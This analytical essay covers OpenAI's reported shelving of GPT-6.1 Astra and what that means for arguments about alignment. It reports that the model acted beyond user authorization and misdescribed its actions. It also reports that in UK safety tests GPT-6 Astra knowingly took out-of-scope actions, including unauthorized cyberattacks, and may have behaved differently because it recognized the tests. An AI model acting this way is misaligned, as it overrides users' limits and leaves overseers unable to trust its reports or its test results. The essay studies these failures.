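In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and did not always describe its actions accurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press reports don't name. It had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness". The same article says OpenAI still has to find out what caused the decline in safety.

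These reports don't say whether the model understood the limits it crossed. Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra provide better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute ran that model in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation.

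The results count most against Garriga-Alonso's observation that smarter models keep getting better at following their developers' intentions, because GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but worse at this. One model from one company doesn't reverse a trend, but it shows that more capability and knowledge don't guarantee improvement. The results also count against the Cosmos essay's expectation that alignment deepens as models grow, although the essay's comparison with an employee who bends the rules to finish a job fits the reported behaviour well.

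Barnett's main claim still holds, because a model may overstep its authority yet answer correctly when asked whether doing so is wrong. A developer could use such answers to check another model's work. But Barnett also cited as evidence GPT-4's tendency to do what users intend, and that tendency seems less reliable in systems that use tools over long periods.

Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting a value and having it describes the UK tests well. The tests support his larger fears less, because nothing in the reports suggests that either model was pursuing a hidden goal of its own. OpenAI may have rewarded persistence too much. This kind of failure is still relevant to his argument, since staying within an authorized scope is much closer to corrigibility than to everyday morality.

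This is more relevant to Wentworth's worry about selecting for good appearances. It has no bearing on whether networks have a simple internal representation of human values, or on what people would want after long reflection. An inaccurate report of finished work can please a user who doesn't check it, so training on users' or raters' approval could encourage such reports, though OpenAI hasn't said this happened. OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release. If it now retrains the model until it passes those tests, the model might respect its limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests.
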